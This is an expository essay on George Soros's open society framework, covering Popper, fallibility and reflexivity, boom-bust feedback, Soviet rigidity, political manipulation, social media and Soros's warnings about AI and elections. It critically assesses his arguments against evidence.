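# George Soros's open society framework and his warnings about AI and digital technology

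## What Soros took from Popper's idea of the open society

George Soros, born in Budapest in 1930, is a Hungarian-American investor and philanthropist who made his fortune with a hedge fund and finances political causes through his Open Society Foundations. He judges political systems by the distinction between open and closed societies, which he learned from the Austrian philosopher Karl Popper. An open society has free thought, criticism and the rule of law, so people can correct errors and remove their rulers without violence. In a closed society, the rulers impose a doctrine by force or, in Soros's later wording, the individual serves the rulers. Soros added two principles of his own, fallibility and reflexivity. Fallibility is the claim that people's overall view of their situation is always biased, inconsistent or both. Reflexivity is the two-way feedback between such views and the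 situation.

From 2018 Soros used this framework to warn about social media companies, state surveillance and artificial intelligence. He gave the first two warnings in speeches at Davos, *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2018) and *Remarks* (2019). Both speeches open his collection *In Defense of Open Society* (Soros, 2019). In its introduction, which also appears in the 2021 Brazilian edition, *Em Defesa da Sociedade Aberta*, he explains that he left his philosophy, the theory behind the warnings, for the last of the six chapters because he feared that so dense a text would drive readers away.

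### Popper's argument

The French philosopher Henri Bergson coined the term "open society" in 1932. *Open Society Unresolved* (Royer and Matei, 2023), a volume from Central European University, describes his version as a half-religious ideal, a love of all mankind that exceptional mystics might spread. Popper gave the term a secular meaning in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). His closed society is magical, tribal or collectivist, and taboos determine how its members live. In his open society, individuals make personal decisions after discussion.

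Popper's case for the open society grew out of his philosophy of science, which holds that nobody can establish a theory as finally true, so researchers advance by trying to refute their theories. Likewise, nobody has perfect knowledge of society, so every plan for organising it will contain mistakes. Communists and Nazis nevertheless claimed to possess the final truth. People who make that claim cannot settle disagreements by argument, because they have ruled out that a dissenter might be right, so they resort to force. Citizens who accept the limits of knowledge need institutions that let people with different opinions and interests live together in peace, and that protect free speech so that someone can point out mistakes. They also need a way to act on the criticism. In *The Soros Lectures*, Soros (2010) quotes Popper's claim that "only democracy provides an institutional framework that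 permits reform without violence".

For the same reason, Popper distrusted blueprints for a whole society and preferred "piecemeal social engineering", limited reforms whose results people can inspect before going further. In *Open Society Needs Defending* (2016), Soros gives the early European Union as an example. Its founders set an attainable objective and a fixed timeline, knowing that each step would make another necessary.

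This is a strong argument against imposing a doctrine but a weaker one for elections, since a person could agree that all rulers err and still prefer a government of experts who take advice. Soros conceded something similar in his 1997 essay "The Capitalist Threat", where he called belief in the open society "a matter of choice, not of logical necessity". Popper's own position also draws on values such as tolerance and plurality, as Royer and Matei stress, and those values do not follow from ignorance alone.

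### From Budapest to the Open Society Fund

Soros was thirteen and Jewish when Germany occupied Hungary in 1944. Adolf Eichmann set up a Jewish Council in Budapest, and Soros worked for it as a messenger. In *Em Defesa da Sociedade Aberta*, he says his first errand was to deliver notices ordering a list of lawyers to report with a change of clothes and food for a day. His father, also a lawyer, told him to deliver the notices and warn each man that obeying meant deportation. One replied that he had always kept the law and that nobody could harm him. Soros's father later explained that normal laws do not hold in abnormal times, and that people obey them at their own risk. He obtained false papers for his family and for other Jews, most of whom survived.

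In 1947 Soros left Hungary, by then under Communist rule, for England. He studied at the London School of Economics, where Popper became his mentor. Soros had lived under both regimes that Popper compared, and Popper's book struck him "with the force of revelation".

Soros turned the idea into a programme in 1979. He was approaching fifty, his hedge fund had grown to $100 million, about $40 million of it his own, and he had more money than his family needed. The Open Society Fund had three aims: to open up closed societies, to make open societies more viable and to promote critical thinking. Its first large project, in South Africa, failed. Apartheid was so pervasive, Soros wrote, that whatever he tried made him part of the system. In Hungary, where he started a foundation in 1984, he paid for activities outside the official ones, on the theory that Communist dogma could not survive exposure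 to alternatives. He credits this approach with helping civil society to flourish while the regime weakened. The regime had many other troubles, so Hungary is only weak evidence for the theory. In a 2009 lecture, Soros said he had learned from the years after 1989 that when a closed society disintegrates, the regime that eventually follows may resemble the old one more than an open society.

### Three models of society

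Soros developed the theory behind the Hungarian grants before the foundation existed. He sketched three models of society in a 1962 essay and set them out at length in *Underwriting Democracy* (1991). Each model pairs a form of society with a way of thinking, and the models differ in how people deal with change.

In an *organic society* nothing changes, so people have no alternatives to consider and assume that things could not be otherwise. Soros calls this the traditional mode of thinking. People who think this way do not distinguish ideas from reality, or social rules from laws of nature. His example is a tribal medicine man who has learned from long experience that certain treatments help but has a false idea of how the body works. When he fails, the tribe blames evil spirits. Nobody has grounds to question him until the tribe encounters a rival form of medicine that works better. Each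 member of such a society has a fixed place in it, like an organ in a body, and no interests apart from those of the whole.

Once people see that things could be different, they have to choose, which requires abstractions, arguments and a way to test both. This is the critical mode of thinking, and it belongs to the *open society*. For Soros, it describes the society as a whole. Many citizens may be dogmatists, but they must defend their dogmas against competitors. This competition works best in natural science, where nature provides a test that doesn't depend on anyone's wishes. In politics, a majority vote under a constitution has to replace that test, and citizens can reverse a decision by the same process. This works only if they care more about the procedure than about their own side winning, and Soros writes that where factions hold opposing dogmas, the result is civil war.

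In this model, freedom means having alternatives only slightly worse than one's present position, so that a person under pressure can move on. Soros does not find the model entirely attractive. In a perfectly open society, friends and spouses would become nearly replaceable, and each person would have to find values alone. He calls this a "deficiency of purpose" and thinks it can drive people towards a doctrine that supplies a purpose.

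A *closed society* offers that relief. Its rulers cannot bring back the organic society, because people cannot forget the alternatives they know of. The rulers can only declare one doctrine supreme and suppress the rest. The way of thinking that goes with this is the dogmatic mode. Contrary evidence threatens the doctrine's authority, so its guardians refuse to admit it. Their explanations grow more tortuous and persuade fewer people. The rulers then use more force, which they must also explain away. The spiral ends in a system of pure compulsion whose ideology no longer bears any resemblance to the facts. Soros's main example was the Soviet Union.

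Popper used the term "closed society" for both the tribe and the totalitarian state. By separating them, Soros could explain why the totalitarian state is brittle. Its subjects remember, or can imagine, a different kind of society, which is also why modest grants for independent activity might damage it. Soros describes his models as theoretical rather than historical and admits that they deal poorly with how societies learn and forget. His model of the organic society also rests on very little evidence about actual tribes. The claim about dogma and force is the most useful part, because readers can check it against the record of real regimes.

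### How the definition and the enemy changed

In the chapter on closed society, Soros also wrote that if the common interest comes before private interests, somebody has to say what the common interest is, and in practice the answer will tend to reflect the interest of the rulers. In 1991 he treated this as one of several consequences of a closed society, but in Davos in May 2022 he used it to define one (Soros, 2022).

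| Date and source | What marks an open society | Main enemy |
|---|---|---|
| 1991, *Underwriting Democracy* | People can criticise any view and reverse any decision | Communism |
| 1997, "The Capitalist Threat" | It is open to improvement and holds a middle ground between state domination and unrestrained markets | Market fundamentalism |
| 2009, *The Soros Lectures* | Criticism and elections, plus voters who value truth and a constitution that divides power | Government propaganda, after the US election of 2004 |
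| 2016, *Open Society Needs Defending* | Elected leaders are supposed to look after the voters' interests | Dictatorships and "mafia states" |
| 2018–2019, Davos remarks | The rule of law prevails over rule by one person, and the state protects rights and freedom | Digital control, by platform companies and then by states with AI |
| 2022, Davos remarks | The state protects the freedom of the individual, who in a closed society serves the rulers | China and Russia, with AI helping repressive regimes |

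Soros's 1997 essay drew wide notice, and a writer for the journal Anthropoetics compared its reception with that of Francis Fukuyama's essay on the end of history. Soros argued that believers in laissez-faire had also begun to claim a final truth, citing economics as their authority. Economists can show that competitive markets allocate resources in the best way if buyers and sellers have perfect knowledge or, in a later version, if supply and demand are independently given. Neither condition holds in financial markets, because traders act on expectations about prices that their own trades then move. Advocates who treated the theorem as proof that all regulation does harm were claiming more than the theory could support. Soros distinguished them from Nazis and Communists, who set out to destroy the open society, because laissez-faire endangers it only inadvertently. He also defended markets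 as an efficient way for people to discover and correct their mistakes, an argument Popper would have recognised.

Followers of the economist Friedrich Hayek saw what Soros called a threat as close to the open society itself. Royer and Matei count Hayek, with Bergson and Popper, as one of the three architects of the concept. Hayek saw the open society as a spontaneous order under abstract rules, and thought governments should not interfere with it.

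The re-election of George W. Bush in 2004 raised a different problem. The United States had free elections and a free press, yet its voters returned a government that, in Soros's view, had invaded Iraq on false pretences. He concluded that freedom to criticise does not guarantee that politicians or voters want the truth, and that Popper's argument about knowledge also needed an argument about power. He therefore went back to the American founders, drawing on the division of powers and on courts where citizens can defend themselves against abuse. The later definitions reflect this change in their stress on law and the role of the state.

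By 2016 he was presenting the newer test, based on whom the state serves, as the one he had held since his student days. In closed regimes, he wrote, rulers manipulate their subjects to serve the rulers' interests. The 1991 chapter does not fully support this account, since it classifies societies by how they think and treats the rulers' advantage as a result. But he had a reason to change the test, because many present-day autocrats have no grand doctrine to impose. Royer and Matei cite the historian Michael Ignatieff, who argues that the new enemies of open society are single-party states without the messianic ideologies of the last century. The newer test covers these regimes, some of which would be missed by a test based on imposed doctrine.

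The older definition explained why closed societies fail: rulers who silence critics lose the means of finding their own mistakes. The newer one identifies a wrong done to the individual but leaves open how well the regime performs, since a ruling party could serve itself and still collect accurate information. Soros still used the older idea in the same 2022 speech, arguing that Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping make enormous mistakes because they rule by intimidation. He cited the invasion of Ukraine and China's Zero Covid policy as examples, and predicted that Xi was bound to fail. Under the newer definition, that prediction needs separate evidence because it no longer follows from the meaning of "closed society". Soros's view of the enemy had shifted again by June 2023, when he named artificial intelligence, in one of the *Essays* on his website, as the main source of the world's "polycrisis",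 meaning many crises at once.

### Can two categories sort real states?

Critics have long complained that the concept is too vague to be useful. Royer and Matei themselves call it underspecified, even in the work of its architects. The political theorist Mark Lilla calls "open society" an oxymoron, because every society has to draw a boundary around its members. Royer and Matei reply that he may be confusing an open society with open borders. This seems fair, since nothing in Popper's argument requires a state to admit everybody.

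Intermediate cases are harder to classify as open or closed. In 1997 Soros discussed Lee Kuan Yew's model for Singapore, which combined a market economy with a repressive state. Hungary holds elections and belongs to the European Union, which Soros regarded as the embodiment of the open society. Yet its government drove out Central European University, which he had founded in 1991 to further Popper's ideals. Soros admitted in 2016 that "the classification is too simplistic" and that history contains many degrees and variations. In his 1997 essay he had already replaced the dichotomy with a middle ground threatened from several sides. By 2022 he was again describing two systems "diametrically opposed to each other".

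Popper had a reply to the charge of vagueness. According to Soros, he declined to define the open society exactly because he thought exact definitions were incompatible with our imperfect understanding. He preferred to describe an arrangement first and label it afterwards. On this approach, the dispute over whether Singapore is open matters little. One first asks what its newspapers may print, whether its courts rule against the government and whether voters could remove the ruling party. The concept can have blurred edges and still have clear cases, such as Norway, which is open, and North Korea, which is closed.

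The reply that institutions can be described one at a time helps Soros less than it helps Popper. Described that way, most countries will turn out to be mixtures of open and closed. These mixed cases matter a great deal to Soros because his warnings about technology compare two camps and predict that one will gain on the other. If surveillance tools mainly strengthen governments that are already closed, the balance between the camps changes. If they also push half-open states such as Hungary towards closure, they change which countries belong to each camp, and a definition with only two categories is too coarse to show that shift until a state counts as closed.

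## Fallibility and reflexivity: how beliefs change the facts they describe

Popper's case for the open society needs only the claim that people make mistakes. Soros adds that their mistakes can change the situation they are mistaken about. For example, investors who overrate a company bid up its shares, and the high price may then help the company grow. Soros developed this idea in financial markets and later used it to explain how the Soviet Union could stay rigid for decades and then collapse within a few years.

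### The two functions of thinking

In Soros's account of fallibility, people can know individual facts, but their overall views still go wrong. His 2013 essay in the *Journal of Economic Methodology* gives two reasons. The world is too complex to grasp without simplifying, and the brain must condense millions of sensory impulses for a consciousness that can handle only seven or eight subjects at once. *The Crisis of Global Capitalism* (Soros, 1998) presents a more radical version, in which every theory, ideology and institution has some flaw. Soros concedes that nobody can test this claim and that it is probably untrue as it stands, since a policy may suit its moment and go wrong only later. He kept it as a working rule because it made him look for the weak point in each investment.

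Reflexivity starts from two functions of thinking. In the cognitive function, people try to understand their situation, so causation runs from the world to the mind. In the manipulative function, which Soros originally called the participating function, they try to change the situation to their advantage, so causation runs from the mind to the world. "Manipulative" here means intentional, not necessarily deceitful.

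In *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987), he wrote the two functions as a pair of equations, which the engineer C. P. Kwong reproduces and analyses in *Mathematical analysis of Soros's theory of reflexivity* (Kwong, 2009):

y = f(x)

x = φ(y)

In the equations y = f(x) and x = φ(y), x is the situation, y is the participants' perception of it, f is the cognitive function and φ is the manipulative function. Working out y from the first equation requires x to be an independent variable, but the second equation makes x depend on y. The manipulative function has the same problem in reverse, because the first equation makes y depend on x. Substituting the second equation into the first gives y = f(φ(y)), with the participants' perception on both sides.

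Soros illustrates the difference with two statements. "It is raining" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes, so a speaker can check it by looking out of the window. "I love you" affects the person who hears it, whose response may change the speaker's feelings and therefore whether the statement is true. In 1998 Soros concluded from such cases that a statement can match the facts either because the speaker understood them or because the statement changed them, so a match does not prove understanding.

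Most events are not reflexive. Registering to vote in a local election, for example, does not change a person's idea of democracy. By contrast, Nikita Khrushchev's speech to the Soviet party congress in 1956 changed how his listeners saw the regime, and some of them later shaped Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. In a lecture to economists, *The Theory of Reflexivity* (Soros, 1994), Soros insisted that reflexivity occurs only intermittently. He reasoned that if it were always present, it would be just another way of looking at events, whereas he meant it as a different way in which events unfold.

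Soros calls the combination of fallibility and reflexivity the human uncertainty principle. The name recalls Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, but quantum events follow known probabilities. Soros means uncertainty in the economist Frank Knight's sense, where nobody knows the odds, or perhaps even the possible outcomes. Knight distinguished this from risk, where the odds are known. The human errors that cause road accidents are risks, because statisticians can count them. The errors behind the euro crisis involved uncertainty. Regulators treated the bonds of all eurozone governments as riskless, although those governments had given up the right to print the money they owed. Soros argues that probability analysis is not much help in understanding such a misconception.

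### Feedback, boom and bust

The two functions form a feedback loop. Negative feedback brings people's views and the situation closer together. For example, a shopkeeper who has overestimated demand sees unsold stock and orders less. Positive feedback drives them further apart, because acting on the mistaken view produces results that seem to confirm it.

Kwong makes the loop precise by treating it as a series of steps in which the situation produces a view and the view produces a new situation. An equilibrium is a pair of values that this process leaves unchanged. The effect of a small disturbance near an equilibrium depends on the product of the slopes of f and φ, which measure how strongly each function responds to a small change. The disturbance dies away if the product is smaller than one in absolute value and grows if it is larger. The equations therefore permit equilibrium, although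 Soros headed the first section of his 1987 chapter on reflexivity "Anti-equilibrium". By 2013 he accepted equilibrium as an extreme case of negative feedback.

A housing market shows how the feedback loop can keep amplifying itself. In an example with invented numbers, each buyer has 20 in cash and bids all of it plus whatever the bank will lend. The bank lends a share of the last sale price.

| Round | Share of last price lent | Loan | New price |
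|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80.0 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 90% | 90.0 | 110.0 |
| 2 | 90% | 99.0 | 119.0 |
| 3 | 90% | 107.1 | 127.1 |
| 4 | 70% | 89.0 | 109.0 |
| 5 | 70% | 76.3 | 96.3 |

When the bank lends 80%, a price of 100 stays at 100. Once it lends 90%, each sale justifies a larger loan, which pays for a higher price. The bank sees its collateral gaining value and concludes that its lending is safe. It mistakenly treats the value of the houses as independent of its own lending, which Soros identifies as the recurring misconception in real estate booms. In round 4 the bank becomes worried and cuts the share to 70%. Two rounds later, the buyer from round 3 owes 107.1 on a house worth 96.3. If the bank repossessed and sold such houses, prices would fall further.

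In this example, the product of the slopes during the boom is 0.9, so prices would eventually have settled at 200 if the bank had kept its terms. The boom ended because the bank changed f, its rule for turning prices into loans. Soros's account of a bust relies on such a change, in which people notice a misconception and start to think differently, but his equations do not specify when or how f changes. Kwong, drawing on earlier work by Birshtein and Borsevici, shows that fixed functions can also generate a boom and a reversal if they differ enough. He also points out that Soros never specified either function, so the equations describe a type of process but cannot be used to calculate its course.

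Soros's fullest description of that process follows a company's earnings and its share price. Every bubble, in his account, combines a real trend with a misconception about it. Investors at first overlook the rise in earnings, then notice it, and their buying reinforces it. If the trend survives a setback, they become more confident and ignore the next one. Expectations move further from earnings until people recognise the misconception. A twilight period follows, in which they stay in the market although they no longer believe in the boom. When the trend turns, prices crash, fall too far and then recover a little. Busts happen faster than booms because investors who have borrowed must sell when prices fall.

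Soros gives several cases from before 2008. In the late 1960s, American conglomerates issued new shares at inflated prices, and the resulting rise in earnings per share seemed to justify those prices. In the 1970s, banks judged countries such as Brazil by the ratio of debt to national income or exports, without seeing that their own loans were improving the ratios. The lending bubble burst in 1982, after the US Federal Reserve raised interest rates.

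These cases support the claim that prices can alter the values they are supposed to reflect. They give less support to the model as a forecasting tool, since negative feedback can cut a boom short at any stage. The historian Robert Skidelsky noted in *The World on a String* (2001), his review of Soros's next book, that Soros now conceded the model did not predict when the bust would come. Soros cites his investment record as evidence for the theory, but that record could owe as much to his judgement. By his own account, his method worked in public markets and failed in private equity, where he had no market price to check his expectations against.

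### Disequilibrium in closed societies

In 1994 Soros applied the model to history and distinguished three conditions, which he compared to water, ice and steam. In normal conditions, people's views and reality tend to converge, or at least something prevents them from drifting too far apart. In the frozen condition, doctrine and reality are far apart and both barely change. His example was the Soviet Union under Stalin. In a revolution, events move faster than anyone can understand them.

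Four years earlier, Soros (1990) had called this frozen condition "static disequilibrium" in *A Perspective On the Collapse of the Soviet System*. The idea is puzzling because positive feedback in markets has to end once people recognise that their views are unrealistic. But an investor who sees the gap between belief and reality can sell, while a Soviet citizen who saw it could do very little. The chapter on closed society in *Underwriting Democracy* adds two further reasons why the gap can last. A dogma appeals to an authority such as God or History, which no observation can contradict. And if its guardians succeed in suppressing new ideas, Soros argues, society does stop changing, which makes the doctrine of a permanent order look correct. As in a bubble, the belief helps to create its own evidence.

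The 1990 lecture dates the peak of the Soviet system to Stalin's last years, when even genetics had to obey Marxist doctrine. The system outlived him by some 35 years. Khrushchev briefly revealed some of the truth about Stalin, but the party hierarchy reasserted itself. In the twilight period that followed, officials upheld the dogma by administrative means after belief in it had gone. The system became more rigid because Stalin's successors, unlike him, could not change the party line at will. As terror eased, bargaining between institutions began to replace central planning, and an informal economy filled the gaps. Reform then hastened the end because it legitimised alternatives, and the system depended on having none. Living standards fell under Gorbachev, and public opinion turned against the regime.

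Soros calls this pattern "almost identical" to the one in financial markets, but the resemblance is looser than that. In markets he had found only an acceleration, and to find a matching standstill he had to turn to American banking, which regulation froze after the Depression. An analyst can plot a share price against earnings, but nobody has a scale for the distance between Marxist doctrine and Soviet life, so it is hard to say beforehand how wide a gap a regime can survive. By the time of the lecture, in November 1990, the Soviet Union was already breaking up.

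In the lecture, Soros also predicted that every economic reform under communism would fail unless the party gave up its control over capital. China's Communist Party kept much of that control, and the economy grew for decades. Soros's explanation of Soviet rigidity may still be right, but China shows that a ruling party can allow some alternatives, for example in business, while suppressing others.

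### One scientific method or two?

Popper held that natural and social scientists should use the same method. They combine a general law with starting conditions to predict a result, or with the result to explain it, and test the law by checking its predictions. Soros thinks this method fails when events have thinking participants. The future depends on decisions people have not yet made, so a good explanation of the last crisis is not enough to predict the next. Tests also require repeatable conditions. A researcher who counts participants' thoughts among those conditions can only infer them from words and actions, while one who leaves them out may treat two cases as the same when the participants' beliefs are quite different.

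Social theories can also change their own subject matter. Heisenberg's discovery did not change the behavior of quantum particles, but Marxism changed the societies it described. A social theorist can therefore succeed by persuading people rather than by being right. In 1991 Soros concluded that "social science" was a false metaphor and "alchemy" a better name, because people can reshape society in ways they cannot reshape natural substances.

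Soros retreated from this position in stages. In 1994 he called the false-metaphor remark an exaggeration, since many everyday social events do follow laws that researchers can test. In *The Soros Lectures* he was "somewhat troubled" by such a sharp division between the natural and social sciences, because biology and the study of animal societies fall in between, but he kept it. His 2013 essay presented the division as a convention under which scholars would agree not to judge social science by the standards of physics, and economists would lose the prestige they gain from treating economics as an exact science.

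Much of this is compatible with Popper's position. He knew that a prediction can influence the event it predicts, which he called the "Oedipus effect", and he denied that universal laws govern history. A shared method need only require researchers to propose conjectures and try to refute them, and Soros describes his own investing this way. He formed a hypothesis, compared it with the market price and took a loss when he found he was wrong. But he had noted in 1998 that a financial hypothesis can make money without being true, provided enough people come to accept it, so a profit may show only that a belief spread.

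In the same journal issue, Eric Beinhocker of the Institute for New Economic Thinking at Oxford replied with *Reflexivity, complexity, and the nature of social science* (2013), arguing that natural science has no timeless laws either. Atoms formed 379,000 years after the Big Bang, so he reasons that the laws of chemistry didn't exist before then. In his view, every science explains regularities that last for a while, and economics has its own, such as patterns in the distribution of income. This answers the objection that social laws are temporary, but not Soros's point that social theories can change what they describe, since publishing a theory of chemistry doesn't change how atoms combine.

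Beinhocker's more important proposal is to classify systems by their structure. A reflexive system needs an environment and at least one agent with a goal. The agent must perceive the environment, act on it and have an internal model that links actions to consequences. It must also be able to revise that model, and the revision may change the model's rules as well as its settings. The bank in the housing example did something similar when it changed how much it would lend. A room thermostat meets the other conditions, but Beinhocker does not count it as reflexive because it cannot revise its model.

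Reflexivity also requires a complex environment. If several thermostats with different targets control one room, the temperature may settle, oscillate or never repeat a pattern. Agents that learn in such an environment will often learn the wrong lesson, because each has limited data and is part of what the others are trying to predict. Soros traced fallibility to the human brain and the complexity of the world, but this argument extends it to any learner in such an environment. Beinhocker concludes that natural and artificial systems can be reflexive too.

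Soros largely conceded. After reading this paper and attending a workshop in Budapest, he wrote in a postscript that his convention might help loosen the hold of rational choice theory in the near term, but "could do more harm than good in the long term". He now wanted researchers to study a spectrum of systems and to redefine scientific method instead of denying the unity of science.

### Is a trading program a thinking participant?

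That change bears on a question Soros had raised in the body of the essay, where he thought it reasonable to ask whether the term "thinking participant" covers apes and dolphins, or a computer program that trades shares. He noted that a computer had beaten Garry Kasparov at chess and that automatic trading systems appeared to be outperforming hedge funds run by people. But he also thought that language, emotions and culture gave humans a far richer inner life than any other creature. He did not answer the question. Language has since become a weak way to tell humans from machines, because AI systems now converse fluently.

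Soros's definitions support different answers to whether a trading program is a participant. If a participant is anything that forms a view of its situation and acts on it, a program that learns from its trades qualifies, while one that follows fixed rules is closer to a thermostat. But he also writes that participants have "a will of their own", and that their thinking is private and not directly observable. A trading program pursues a target that its owner chose, and engineers can inspect its code, though they may learn little from it about what a learning system will do next.

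Whether an AI system can be a participant in Soros's framework depends on whether a goal supplied by somebody else can count as the system's own, and whether its internal states are views or merely facts about a machine. Soros divides reality into an objective aspect, observable events, and a subjective aspect, participants' thinking. If a trading program belongs wholly to the objective aspect, the only participants are the people who build and use it, and its mistakes are products of their fallibility. If it also has a subjective aspect, it holds fallible views of its own, and traders must guess at them as they guess at one another's. In either case, a program that buys because prices are rising will push them higher, so the feedback in prices remains.

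## How manipulation can displace the search for truth, from advertising to AI

The US election of 2004 convinced Soros that freedom to criticise does not guarantee a search for truth. Politicians debate to win office, and a false picture of the world may help them more than a true one. His later warnings about social media and AI extend this point, since both offer new ways to shape what voters believe.

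### The flaw Soros found in Popper

Soros set out the problem in *From Karl Popper to Karl Rove* (Taipei Times, 2007), an essay whose title refers to George W. Bush's chief political strategist. Soros argues that anyone who tries to impose a false view in science or industry meets resistance from the external world, while a political candidate works on voters' perception of the world, which is much easier to change. Free debate can therefore fail to improve voters' understanding, even in a country with independent media and fair elections.

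In his third lecture of October 2009, Soros restated this in terms of the two functions of thinking, the cognitive (understanding the world) and the manipulative (changing it to one's advantage). Popper had assumed that the cognitive function would take precedence. Soros admitted that he had made the same assumption, even though manipulation was central to his own theory of markets.

Soros also thought that Bush's supporters felt no need to respect the facts, which put opponents who did at a disadvantage. One of his examples was the 2004 election, when John Kerry's opponents insinuated that Kerry, a decorated Vietnam veteran, was a coward, and presented Bush, who had avoided service in the war, as the true patriot. The Republican pollster Frank Luntz had said that he learned from George Orwell's *1984*. Soros wondered how such methods could succeed in a country without a Ministry of Truth.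 He concluded that Americans had become so used to prepackaged messages that they no longer minded being deceived.

Soros proposed turning Popper's assumption into an explicit requirement. In an open society, citizens must value the truth and punish politicians they catch deliberately deceiving them. Journalists and teachers would help by exposing manipulation techniques, an effort Soros compared to inoculating the public. He conceded that if citizens do not meet this requirement, free debate will not necessarily produce more far-sighted policies than an authoritarian regime that suppresses dissent.

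Popper could have replied that elections can correct mistakes even when politicians lie, because voters can remove a government whose policies have visibly failed. The Iraq war partly supports this. Voters re-elected Bush in 2004, but by 2007 Soros himself described Americans as awakening from a bad dream. The correction came after years of war, so manipulation delayed it but did not prevent it.

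### Two fallacies about reality

Soros traces Popper's assumption to what he calls the *Enlightenment fallacy*. Enlightenment philosophers treated reason as a searchlight that illuminates a reality passively waiting to be discovered. This view worked very well in the study of nature, so people extended it to human affairs, where people's thinking also changes the reality they are thinking about. Soros calls this kind of error a "fertile fallacy", useful knowledge that people stretch beyond its proper range. He compares fertile fallacies to bubbles in financial markets, which also start from something real.

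The *postmodern fallacy* is the opposite mistake. Its adherents notice that people can manipulate reality and conclude that there is no objective reality, only competing narratives. Soros dismissed this view out of hand, because it conflicted with his respect for objective reality, until he read an article by the journalist Ron Suskind. It quoted a member of the Bush camp as saying "when we act, we create our own reality". If politicians could do that, they would have no reason to put truth before power.

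Soros answers that manipulators can change what people believe and do, but they do not get the results they want, because the outcome also depends on facts they have not understood. They can narrow the gap between intention and outcome only by understanding the situation better, so the cognitive function should guide the manipulative one. He again uses Iraq as his example. Bush rallied the nation behind an invasion meant to establish American supremacy, but the United States lost power and influence instead.

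The argument is a stronger reason for a country to want truthful politics than for an individual politician to be truthful. Bush won re-election before most of the harm became clear, and other people suffered the worst of it. Voters also have a weak reason to check claims, because each would spend time doing so for the sake of a single vote. Soros did not solve this problem, and he admitted that his regard for objective reality was a personal belief, similar to a religious one, and that Americans would find the truth requirement hard to meet.

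Divergence is also less certain than he suggests. In the same lecture, he criticised the Obama administration for trying to revive the economy by talking up the financial markets. He called the idea half true, since rising share prices had let banks raise capital, but feared that disappointment would follow. The United States did not fall back into recession in the next few years. Other policies helped, so this does not prove that optimism worked. But Soros's own theory of reflexivity implies that a belief can sometimes bring about the facts that justify it.

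### From testing messages to holding attention

Soros also draws the link to technology in the 2009 lecture. Late in the nineteenth century, companies found they could earn more by branding and advertising their products. They began to study what motivates consumers, test messages and hold focus groups. Soros calls this process reflexive because the research changed the public it studied. Consumers learned to respond to advertising, and companies adapted their messages to the new responses.

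Advertisers were shaping demand, which economists had treated as given. Democratic theorists had similarly assumed that candidates would present their programmes and voters would choose between them. They did not expect candidates to find out what voters wanted to hear and then say it.

In his 2018 Davos speech, Soros applied a similar concern to Facebook and Google. He began with network effects, which make a platform more valuable as more people join. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach its first billion users and about half as long to reach the second. Because the companies earn their money from advertising, they also need as much of each user's attention as they can get. Soros said this leads them to engineer addiction deliberately, as casinos do when they hook gamblers into losing money they don't have. He argued that users lose part of their autonomy, or what John Stuart Mill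 called "the freedom of mind", when somebody else directs their attention, and that those who grow up this way may have difficulty regaining it. People without this freedom are easy to manipulate politically. Soros said such manipulation had already played an important role in the 2016 US election, and he feared worse if platforms allied with authoritarian states.

The early steps describe a business model, and Soros supported them with figures, such as the two companies' control of more than half of internet advertising revenue. He gave no comparable evidence that heavy use destroys autonomy or that losing autonomy changes how people vote. El País' *The Anxious Euphoria of Davos* (2018) reports that a technology executive thought Soros was exaggerating but conceded that some of the problems were real.

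Soros mentions fallibility and reflexivity only once in the speech, near the end, when he says that both operate at full force in a revolutionary period. He does not use them to explain the platforms, though his account of advertising would have let him. A platform records what holds a user's attention and shows more of it. This changes the user's habits, and the platform measures the new ones. A company that mistakes these habits for the user's original wishes makes the same error as the bank that thought house prices were independent of its lending.

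Soros made a more specific accusation at Davos in January 2020. He suggested that Facebook and Donald Trump were developing "a kind of informal mutual assistance operation or agreement" (Burton, 2020, *George Soros to start $1 billion university to fight authoritarianism*). Facebook would help Trump win re-election, and Trump would protect Facebook. Soros offered no evidence at the time (The Washington Times, 2020), and a Facebook spokesman called the claim "just plain wrong".

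Eight days later, in *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook*, Soros (2020) listed what he considered evidence. Facebook had placed staff inside Trump's 2016 campaign to improve its advertising, Zuckerberg had met Trump in the Oval Office in September 2019, and Facebook had decided not to fact-check political ads. These facts suggest that the two men's interests overlapped, but don't show that they had an agreement. Facebook had also offered to place staff in Hillary Clinton's campaign, which declined.

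An experiment during the 2020 campaign offers some evidence on whether Facebook's advertising could have had the effect Soros feared. Researchers removed political ads from some users' Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the election. *Don't Panic Yet* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of the evidence on AI and elections, reports that they found no effect on turnout, polarisation or views of the candidates. The experiment is a poor test of the broader argument about attention, because ads are only part of a feed and six weeks is short compared with years of habit.

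### Does AI have nothing to do with reality?

In *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, Soros (2023) argues that people are both participants who want to change the world in their favour and observers who want to understand it as it is. This is the same distinction between the two functions, but here he gives it a moral role. He says that knowing how the two aims interfere with each other helps him distinguish right from wrong. In his view, AI destroyed this scheme because it "has absolutely nothing to do with reality". It creates its own reality, he says, and when that fails to match the world, people discard the result as a hallucination.

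Taken literally, the claim that AI has no connection to reality is false, and it is hard to reconcile with Soros's description, in the same essay, of neural networks that learn skills by analysing data. Those data are largely records of the world, such as news reports, photographs and scientific papers. The records contain mistakes, so a model's connection to the world is indirect and imperfect, but so is that of a student who learns history from books. The outputs can also be compared with the facts. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, checked claims that AI systems and people made while arguing about British policy. Some models were more accurate on average than the people, and others were far less accurate. Such differences would make no sense if AI had no connection to reality. When people discard a hallucination, they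 correct an error by checking it against the world, as Popper would have wanted.

Soros's worry is more serious when nobody checks whether claims are true. An AI model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, so readers cannot spot the error from the style. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, note that chatbots often answer questions about elections incorrectly and that users do not always know this. Fabricated recordings look like evidence of events that never happened. They also make it easier for politicians to dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend". All of these problems damage people's ability to act as observers.

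### The warning about the 2024 elections

In the 2023 essay, Soros predicted that AI would "undoubtedly play an important role" in the 2024 US election, and probably in a British one. He expected malicious actors to use it for disinformation and deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images, video or audio.

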